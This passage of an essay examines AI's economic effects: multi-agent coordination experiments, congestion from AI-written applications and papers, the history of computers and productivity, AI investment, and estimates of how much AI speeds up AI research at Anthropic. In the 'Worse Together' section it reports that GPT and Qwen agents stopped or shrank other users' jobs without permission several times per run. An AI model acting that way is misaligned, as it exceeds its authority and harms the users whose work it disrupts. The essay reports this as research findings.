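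*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested a market in which trust matters more. The sellers are experts, like car mechanics, who know what a customer needs when the customer doesn't. In an earlier experiment with people, about 50% to 60% of sellers took part. With AI agents, participation was often close to 100%, but trade was concentrated among far fewer sellers. More trade doesn't always mean a healthier market, since some AI customers kept going back to experts when they would have earned more by staying out, and some AI experts traded at a loss.

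Agents that run on the same model can also coordinate poorly because they make the same choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each group of nine agents could send requests to two resources, A and B. A group finished all eight of its jobs if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When all nine agents were given the same number, 17 of 24 groups running on the model Sol sent every request to A and finished only six jobs. The other seven groups did worse. When the agents were given different numbers, nine of the 24 groups finished all eight jobs, although the total number of requests to A barely changed.

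### "Worse Together"

Coordination gets harder when agents work for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each user their own agent with having a single agent serve everyone. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios where users shared a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. Nobody could have everything they wanted, but reasonable compromises were available. The separate agents did worse overall than the single agent in all four settings, even when they could message each other.

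The results for Claude Opus 5 are typical of the pattern, though the size of the gap varied by model.

| Shared resource | Each user has an agent | One agent serves everyone | Best remedy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, as a share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% | Adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight |
| Software release queue, as a share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% | 97%, with a lead and a known order of priority |
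| Clinic calendar, share of urgent cases handled fully | 70.5% | 84.3% | 95.3%, with clearer instructions |

Some of the failures came from lost information. In the group orders and bookings, one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order had almost always received the message with this request, but often acted before reading it. A simple software change that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages made 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed.

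In the clinic, by contrast, when the facts arrived over several calls and Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, at least one agent had all the information it needed in 80% of cases. The agents often chose a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Telling them to book urgent patients the same day, along with two other instructions, more than closed the gap.

In the computing-budget scenario, nobody had decided whose work came first. As groups grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25%. Paliskara and colleagues think no agent took responsibility for setting priorities, much as in the teams that built the sepsis program. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same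 scenario without it, but few users would let someone else's agent interfere with their jobs.

A lead agent works well inside a company, where an executive can impose priorities. Two rival appliance makers bidding for the same factory time have no common boss, and neither would tell the other's agent how much the time is worth to it. They need a price, an auction or a rule that both accept. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, the main technical standards already let agents reach a resource, pay for it and prove who they are, but none determines which agents get it when many want it.

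### Congestion

When it takes almost no effort to apply, submit or make an offer, people do more of it. Suppose a thousand people compete for a hundred jobs and each doubles the number of applications they send. The same hundred people get hired, but employers have twice as many applications to read. Each applicant gains by sending more as long as the others don't, so nobody has a reason to stop.

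Job applications seem to be moving this way. *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (Past the Bots, 2026), published by a company that sells résumé tools, reports data from the software firm Workday showing that the median filled job attracted 69 applicants, up from 58 a year earlier, and that 84% of job seekers used AI in their search. LinkedIn's chief executive says people send 30% more applications than before the pandemic and that it is harder to know who can do the job (Burleigh, 2026, *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*). Workday found that filling a job still took about 60 days, but *The job application got faster. The job search got worse* (Walker, 2026) reports that hiring is taking longer. AI is only one possible cause of the increase in applications, since a weak job market would also bring more applicants per opening.

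In principle, more applicants let employers choose better people. If ability follows a normal distribution and the extra applicants are as good as the rest, the best of 69 applicants is about 3% further above average than the best of 58. But employers have to identify that person, and if their judgment of applicants has a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, a drop to 0.48 is enough to cancel the gain. Such a drop is easy to imagine once applicants can produce a polished, personal cover letter in seconds, because the letter is no longer evidence that they write well or care about this job in particular.

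The data are better for scientific publishing. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before formal review, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, many of whom are volunteers. From October 1, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its tools.

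arXiv's cap applies to whoever submits a paper, not to every author, so telescoper (2026), an astrophysics blogger, expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects that science now enters the record only as fast as moderators have time to review it. That is a fair description, but moderators would still have to get through the papers if arXiv lifted the cap.

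STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives the organizers' expectation for 2027 as 1,200 to 1,600. STOC lists 1,665, even with a new limit of five papers per author. Submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, tripled in a year to 60,000.

STOC also worries about authors who submit AI-generated results they can't explain. It now requires a 20-to-30-minute video of an author presenting each paper in person. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers skip the video, but also let them reject a paper for a poor talk alone. Watching every video would take nearly 700 hours, or about seven for each of the 99 committee members. The requirement probably helps even if few people watch, because submitting a paper takes the author some time again. Shahidi and colleagues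 predicted this kind of response, and suggested that social networks might charge for each post.

A fee can reduce the number of applications without anyone having to judge their quality. At $5 each, applying for ten jobs costs $50 and applying for a thousand costs $5,000. But fees also keep out people with little money, and a cap on submissions can hold back a productive researcher.

AI can do part of the screening, such as rejecting incomplete applications, checking proofs and finding earlier papers with the same result. It is harder to predict which applicant will be good at the job in three years, or which theorem other researchers will build on. Automating the short task of writing an application or a paper therefore increases the demand for long-horizon judgment, at least until institutions find ways to limit the number of submissions.

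### Costs that better information doesn't remove

AI should greatly reduce the costs of not knowing facts that someone could look up or test. A buyer, for example, may not know who sells a part, what other suppliers charge for it or whether the last delivery was complete. Finding out such things takes up much of the day for the clerks, buyers and salespeople counted in Wallis and North's estimate.

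Automation is less able to resolve conflicting interests. The appliance company wants to pay less for heating elements and the supplier wants to charge more, however well both understand the market. AI could reduce Williamson's problem by writing a longer contract that covers more of what might go wrong. But if either company can gain by breaking its word, the other needs a reason to trust it, such as a deposit, a court that will enforce the contract or a long record of fair dealing. A new AI agent has no such record, and building one takes years.

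Nobody has measured how the 55% divides between these two kinds of cost. Suppose two thirds of it is information work, AI cuts the cost of that work by 90%, and the rest stays the same. The economy could then produce about 49% more with the same resources, or about 4% a year if the change took ten years. Congestion would reduce this gain somewhat. The direct savings would therefore be large compared with those from most new technologies, but far from transformative.

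The effect on long-horizon work could matter more. If agents made it easy to buy factory time by the month, fifty appliance makers could share a few plants, and none would have to predict its own sales for twenty years. If their sales rose and fell independently, the total would vary about one-seventh as much, relative to its size, as one company's sales, so the plants would be easier to plan. But their sales wouldn't be fully independent, since a housing slump would hurt all fifty at once. The plants' owners would still have to decide how many to build.

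## Why computers took decades to raise productivity, and what AI has done so far

The closest precedent in economic history for AI that does only short-horizon tasks is firms' adoption of computers. From the 1950s on, computers took over payroll, ledgers, ticket reservations, stock records and much of the arithmetic in engineering. A clerk could finish most of these jobs within a day, and a supervisor could check them in less time. People still decided what to make, whom to hire and where to build.

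For decades, economists struggled to find the effect of computers on growth. In a 1987 book review, Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) explains that the remark became famous because American productivity growth had slowed sharply after 1973 and people wondered whether computers would reverse the slowdown.

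The table uses Federal Reserve figures to split growth in US output per hour into its sources. All figures are percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 1948–1973 | 1974–1995 | 1996–2003 | 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (growth in TFP) | 2.08 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| Investment | 0.94 | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.55 |
| A more skilled workforce | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 3.21 | 1.50 | 3.25 | 1.30 |

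Growth in output per hour more than halved as computers spread, then doubled and stayed higher for eight years before falling back. By the end of those eight years, output per hour was about 15% higher than it would have been at the 1974–1995 pace, though computers don't account for all of that gain. Even in those years, growth only returned to its rate before 1973, when few firms owned a computer.

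Meanwhile, computing became cheaper faster than some economists would believe. Edward Denison distrusted the official price indexes, which adjust for improvements such as speed and memory, because nobody had recorded such a decline before. Triplett notes that similar indexes in other countries then fell about as fast, and those for computer chips fell even faster. The official index for computers fell by roughly 15% a year, a rate that would cut a price by 97% between 1973 and 1995.

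Computers may not have caused the productivity slowdown. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the real puzzle was what had happened to science and invention. But that does not explain why so much cheap computing added so little to productivity.

### A small share of the economy's equipment

The simplest explanation is that there weren't many computers, measured by their value. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel tested this in 1994 with the standard formula for growth accounting:

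growth in output = (computers' share of costs × growth in computers) + (other capital's share × its growth) + (labor's share × its growth) + TFP growth

If computers make up 1% of costs and their number grows 20% a year, they add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth. Oliner and Sichel found about the same contribution for the 1980s, when computers were around 2% of the capital stock. Even when Oliner and Sichel assumed that computers earned a far higher return than other equipment, the contribution rose only to 0.3 or 0.4 points.

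Computers looked more important than this because firms kept buying them. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that computers' share of real US equipment investment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to more than 27% in 1996. But firms replace a computer after a few years and keep a furnace for decades, so computers made up a much smaller share of the equipment in use than of new purchases.

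One would also expect this small share if computing and human work are complements. Triplett discusses the complaint that people buy ever faster machines but type letters no faster than before, and observes that "the technical bottleneck is often the human input."

### Gains that the statistics missed or customers kept

Banks and insurers were among the heaviest users of computers, and their output is very hard to define. If an insurer settles a claim in a day instead of a month and charges the same premium, its customers are better off but its measured output may not change. Economic statistics also leave out much of the convenience that computers bring.

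Mismeasurement probably hid some gains, but it can't explain the whole pattern. To do so, the errors would have had to get much worse after 1973 and then much better around 1996, when the same statistics began to record fast growth. Triplett also discusses how people may have overestimated the gap to be explained because they looked at the number of new products, when growth depends on that number as a proportion of existing products. A shop that sells 1,000 products can grow its range by 10% by adding 100, but once it sells 10,000, it must add 1,000 to grow by the same percentage.

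Competition could also have hidden the gains from computers in two ways. An appliance maker might use computers to win customers from a rival, which then buys computers to win them back. Both companies spend more, but together they make no more appliances than before. Or both might use computers to cut their costs, and then have to cut their prices by the same amount. In that case productivity rises, but the benefit goes to customers and neither company's profits improve.

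There is good evidence for the second version. In 1996 Lorin Hitt and Erik Brynjolfsson found that computers had made large American firms more productive and benefited their customers, but they found no clear effect on profits. According to Triplett, Kenneth Flamm calculated that buyers' gains from cheaper chips were worth about 8% of annual GDP growth. So a lack of extra profit from computers then, or from AI now, is weak evidence that the technology does nothing.

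### Electric motors in steam-age factories

In 1990 the economic historian Paul David offered a different explanation, based on how factories had adopted electricity. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried power from the shafts down to each machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, even when this didn't suit the order of work.

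At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* reports that this gained them almost nothing. The large gains came when each machine got its own small motor. Builders could then leave out the heavy shafts and put up light, single-story factories, and managers could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them.

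This change took decades. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, dates its start to the 1890s. Electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing only around 1920, and the transition wasn't complete until the 1940s. Owners had good reason to wait, because the old factories still worked and were expensive to tear down. The Federal Reserve's longer series fits David's account, with output per hour growing by 1.7% a year from 1890 to 1918 and 2.7% from 1919 to 1929.

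Brynjolfsson and Hitt looked for the same delay in computing by following 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994 (*Computing Productivity*, 2003). Over a single year, additional computers raised a firm's output by about as much as their share of costs would suggest. Over five to seven years, the gain was up to five times as large. They concluded that the larger gains came once firms had also retrained people, changed procedures and moved decisions to different staff. Part of the difference may be statistical, since errors in the data distort one-year changes more than longer ones, and well-run firms may also have bought more computers.

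Work of this kind can make productivity look worse before it looks better. Suppose 50 of the appliance company's 1,000 employees spend a year redesigning how it handles orders. The company ships 5% fewer ovens with the same payroll, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. Its accounts record the 50 salaries as a cost but leave out the value of the new system. If that system later lets everyone ship 8% more ovens, measured productivity jumps, and the year of redesign isn't counted as an input. On a graph, the dip and the later climb look like a J.

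Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this the *productivity J-curve*. In 2021 they estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 would be about 16% above the official level if it included the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment from firms' stock market values, so the estimate depends on investors having valued those firms correctly. The idea is also hard to test while a change is under way, because a disappointing productivity figure could mean either that firms are building something valuable or that they are wasting their time.

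### What may be different this time

The history of computers is strong evidence that cheap short-horizon work can spread through an economy for 20 years without raising growth much, but weaker evidence that the eventual gain must be small. Jones and Tonetti's historical accounting attributes most of American TFP growth since 1950 to machines taking over human tasks, so automation may have kept growth from falling even in years when growth didn't visibly speed up.

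Before AI, software did only what a programmer had spelled out. An insurer that wanted to automate claims had to interview its clerks, write down their rules, pay programmers to code them, and discover the exceptions no clerk had mentioned. Such work was much of the reorganizing that took so long. AI can read the old claims, propose the rules, write the code and run the new system beside the old one, and a person can compare the results within days. The experiment with 515 startups described earlier suggests that firms can learn within weeks where to use AI.

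Most of the delay with electricity came from the time it took to replace buildings, which AI can't do quickly either. But a company whose work is mainly on computers doesn't have to rebuild to use AI. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports that people and businesses have adopted AI faster than they adopted personal computers or the internet at a comparable stage.

Deciding how to reorganize work around a new technology remains a long-horizon task. In the 1890s, a factory owner could have compared the power bills of steam and electricity in a month. It took much longer to see that the electric motor made a different kind of factory possible, and an owner who saw it still had to risk a great deal of money on the idea.

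### Spending on AI

AI companies and their suppliers are spending enough to change GDP even if AI turns out to be useless. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) puts investment in data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of American GDP. This already exceeds the telecom boom of the late 1990s. The argument that computers were too small a part of the economy to matter therefore applies less well to AI.

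Yet this spending has added little to American output. Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, ran the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, data center spending exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but GDP was only 0.3% higher than it would have been without the boom. About three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. When a company imports a $100,000 server, investment rises by $100,000, net exports fall by the same amount, and GDP does not change.

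Shareholders who feel richer spend more, so the rise in AI companies' share prices has also raised GDP, by about as much as the construction has. Together they have raised it by about 0.6%. In Furman's simulation, if both disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter of a point lower in the year after.

None of this is a gain in productivity. The simulation leaves out any benefit from using AI. The boom may even hold back other firms for now. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell 22% in a year. Furman expects the extra demand to keep interest rates higher, which would make the appliance company's second plant more expensive to finance. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) adds that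 demand from data centers has raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to push up inflation.

### Productivity from using AI

American output per hour is growing well by recent standards. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, reports an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Quarterly figures vary widely, so growth over a full year is a better guide. That was 2.4%, up from the first estimate of 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth also averaged about 2.4% over the three years to mid-2026, against 1.5% in the 2010s, according to Axios' *Fed officials warn AI's economic costs may arrive faster than benefits* (2026).

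But the improvement began before most companies had adopted AI. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small and that older causes probably explain the recent rise. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports Furman's July estimate that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. At Furman's average rate of 2.1% a year, output per hour rose about 14% over that period, so AI would account for about a thirtieth of the increase. In November, Furman still called the signs of higher productivity from AI "debatable and not large."

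If AI were behind the rise, productivity should be growing faster in the industries best suited to it. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) compares more exposed industries, such as information and finance, with less exposed ones, such as construction and hotels. Productivity does seem to grow faster in the more exposed industries, but it already did before generative AI, and the pattern has changed little since.

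Output per hour can also rise because workers have more equipment. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a model that sorts the past into periods of fast and slow growth. At the end of 2025, the model gave a 57% chance of a fast period based on output per hour, but only 21% based on TFP, which accounts for the extra equipment. Speaking before the strong third quarter, the economist Ilian Mihov went further in the July article, arguing that higher TFP explained none of the productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 and that TFP was falling in 2026.

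These figures are less discouraging than they look. When the San Francisco Fed's economists gave their model only the data up to 1997, its results were also inconclusive, although output per hour was more encouraging than TFP. The fast growth of the late 1990s had already begun, but the data available then gave good reason to doubt it.

Firms' own reports also suggest that AI adoption is at an early stage, though the figures vary widely with the question and the firms surveyed. Census Bureau data in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (2026) show about 18% of American firms using AI at the end of 2025, and Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses used AI. Larger firms adopt AI more often,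 so surveys that include many of them produce higher figures.

Companies often make only shallow use of AI. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that American executives believed AI had made their firms more productive, but measured gains were smaller than they thought. The executives expected larger gains later, and the gains so far seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before.

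Furman sorts firms into three groups. Most hardly use AI. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have gained little output from the extra hours, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps 10% have found uses that make them much more productive. Suppose this last group produces 10% more per hour, another 10% of firms produce 5% less, and the rest don't change. If the firms are of similar size, the average rises by only 0.5%, and almost all of the possible gain is still to come. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at around 2.5% a year, up from 1.5%, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley predict.

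The work of Furman's old office is a good example of what remains. Furman's *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the Council's 35 people used to do. With AI, the same 35 people could produce 3.5 times as many memos and reports, but that wouldn't lead a president to make 3.5 times as many good decisions. Furman treats what the Council should do in the future as a separate and more important question.

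When AI takes over one task, another can also become the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how its staff prepare for podcast interviews mostly by writing questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions than they could, the quality of an interview would depend on the follow-up questions they thought of during the conversation. The essay also notes that by February 2026 AI had matched experts on GDPval, a large set of realistic work tasks, while its effect on the economy remained muted.

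### Whether organizations set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect this gap between what AI can do and what the economy gets from it to persist. They think AI will transform society and models will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of change to depend more on people and organizations than on the models. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones.

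Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Some people expect very capable AI to cure nearly every disease within years. Others reply that AI may find drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials but also ask how to make them faster, for instance by testing more on computers or changing how regulators work. They think bottlenecks should be studied and, where possible, removed.

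If they are right, the difference between AI that does only short-horizon tasks and AI that does everything may matter little for a decade or more, because hospitals, ministries and appliance makers would take that long to make use of either. But some of the delay in a clinical trial has nothing to do with organizations, and is much harder to remove by improving institutions. Even if a regulator approves a trial in a week instead of a year, finding out whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless an earlier sign reliably predicts it.

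A good reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that slow organizations don't have to change if others can replace them. An appliance maker that needs ten years to reorganize around AI matters less if a new company can take its customers in three years. The new company has no old procedures to replace, and AI makes it cheaper to start. Similarly, manufacturers got the most from electric motors in factories designed for them.

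The reply works best for products that a small team can make and sell online. A new oven maker still needs a plant, safety certificates and a reputation for safe ovens. A new hospital or bank also needs a license, and nobody can set up a rival to a drug regulator. Because these fields make up a large part of the economy, competition from new firms could speed up the average a good deal but still leave it far short of tenfold.

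The evidence so far fits Kapoor and colleagues' view, because AI has improved much faster than national productivity. Furman adds that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do, and would still have plenty to gain if the models stopped improving. But this evidence mostly concerns models that could work for minutes or hours, and time horizons reached a working week only in 2026. It also concerns ordinary firms, whereas the companies that develop AI can use a new model before anyone else, employ people who know how to direct it, and don't need a license to run experiments on their own computers.

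## What automating the short tasks has done for AI research

A researcher who wants a model to learn faster chooses an idea to pursue, writes code for an experiment, runs it and studies the results. Tests can check much of the code within minutes, but the researcher may not know for months whether the idea was a good choice. AI took over the coding well before it could choose what to study, so AI research is the best-measured case of what happens when machines do the short tasks and people keep the long ones.

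AI companies have quickly handed their coding over to AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. AI has taken over whole pieces of research more slowly. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

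### Eight times as much code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day, on average, as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa, who works at METR, used this figure to estimate *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies what one researcher gets done. An uplift of 3 means AI helps as much as making every researcher three times faster at everything, including thinking and talking to colleagues.

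Suppose coding took half of a researcher's time before AI, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and the rest of the job is 1. Then

uplift = (increase in code)^½ × (increase in other work)^½

When σ is 1, researchers still spend half their time on each kind of work, so the amount of other work stays the same. The uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The ceilings calculated earlier depended heavily on σ, but this estimate hardly does, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced and not from how fast AI made them at producing it. If M is the increase in code, g the speed-up in coding per hour and U the uplift, the general CES formula implies that

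M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 gives the values in the table.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If σ is 0.5, researchers spend less time coding as AI makes it faster. To produce 8 times the code in a third of the time they used to spend, they must code 23 times faster, which leaves time for about 1.7 times as much other work. If σ is 2, they spend most of the day coding, so AI needs to make them only about five times faster at coding. They do much less other work, but the extra code makes up for it.

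The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that, near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the estimate disappears when code increases by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which is close to the 8 used here. If code had increased a hundredfold, the same method would give an uplift of 10 with σ at 1 and only about 3.8 with σ at 0.5.

Eightfold growth in code also rules out strict complements (σ = 0), at least if researchers need all the code they write. Under strict complements, Amdahl's law applies, so researchers could at most double their output even if coding took no time, and they would need at most twice as much code.

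Kwa gets the lower bound of 0.5 for σ from the same table, since a smaller value would require coding to be more than 23 times faster and to take up less than 17% of researchers' time. But this σ is between coding and the rest of the job, which includes running experiments, reading papers and writing up results. Much of that work also gets quick feedback, so the bound doesn't show how well short-horizon tasks can replace choosing what to study.

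### Doubts about the code figure

A line of code may be worth less than it used to be, because AI often takes more lines to do the same thing. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If the true factor at Anthropic is 1.83, the middle of that range, 8 times as many lines is equivalent to about 4.4 times as many written without AI. Kwa also tried a version of the model in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. This gave an uplift of 2.3 to 2.7, and correcting for the extra lines as well reduced it to 1.8 to 2.1.

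Wordiness probably can't explain most of the increase. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 5.8 times in early 2026, and Kwa has heard that the newer models are not much wordier.

Some of the extra code also goes into the "Cadillac tasks" described earlier. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a whole statistical analysis for a single check. Researchers may also spend too much time coding because AI has made it more fun. The developers in METR's experiment thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so people can badly misjudge how best to spend their time.

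Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Nate Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, useful code may have grown by a factor of only about 2.5. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also objects to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single measure. Kwa still considers an uplift above 2 likely, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate, partly because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also made the rest of the job just 1.3 times faster, the estimated uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.2.

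Surveys don't establish how much AI has helped AI research. Participants in a survey by METR (2026) typically said that AI made them 3 times faster but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff reported a median productivity gain of 4 times in March 2026. In a May review, METR (2026) called that survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its question framing and people's poor record of answering such questions accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for every hour that passed.

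### From faster researchers to faster research

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so doubling their speed doesn't double the speed of research. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With an uplift of 2.83 and no extra computing power, research goes 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. With Rush's figures, research would go only about 1.3 times as fast.

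These estimates are consistent with what Anthropic wrote in April 2026, when it released information about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment." One would expect this if AI had mainly sped up the short-horizon part of the job.

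### METR's assessment of Anthropic

By autumn, Anthropic seemed to be moving faster. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

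METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

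Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that its models are less tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the added speed, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level, close to Kwa's 1.77 for the spring. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

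Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. Anthropic had the right to remove nonpublic material, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the removed material. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic had removed the analysis behind that finding.

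Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

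The doubling applies to tasks with clear answers, so we can't infer from it that AI is improving as quickly at long-horizon work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". Progress therefore doubled while people still did much of the most important work.

### How much faster the researchers must be

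If AI has really doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from the doubling in three steps. (Cotra now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the removed material.)

A model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on how well the algorithms use that power. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labor has to increase by the square of this speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra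 thinks labor may now have to increase around 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report an increase of about 12 times.

This is far above Kwa's estimate, partly because Kwa's covers an earlier period and counts only coding. The two estimates also use different models. The formula Kwa uses doesn't treat training compute as a separate source of progress that AI leaves unchanged, so an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double the overall pace.

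The required uplift would be much smaller if Anthropic had also run more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers became faster would have a strong incentive to give them more computing power, since they would otherwise run out of ways to test their ideas. Accounting for the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace doubles if researchers and computing power for experiments both double, so the uplift needs to be only 2 instead of 3.5.

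METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause, but computing power for experiments is a separate quantity. Anthropic certainly had more computing power to use. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much went to research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they divide their computing power, which could help settle the question.

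### When the feedback loop speeds itself up

Better AI speeds up AI research, which then produces still better AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists summarize this with r, the returns to research effort. Each time the total research done so far doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.5, doubling the total amount of research makes the AI workforce 2.8 times as large. Doubling the total again takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 71% of the time the previous doubling took. If r is 0.7, the workforce grows only 1.6 times as large, and the next doubling takes 23% longer than the last. Progress therefore accelerates if r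 is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

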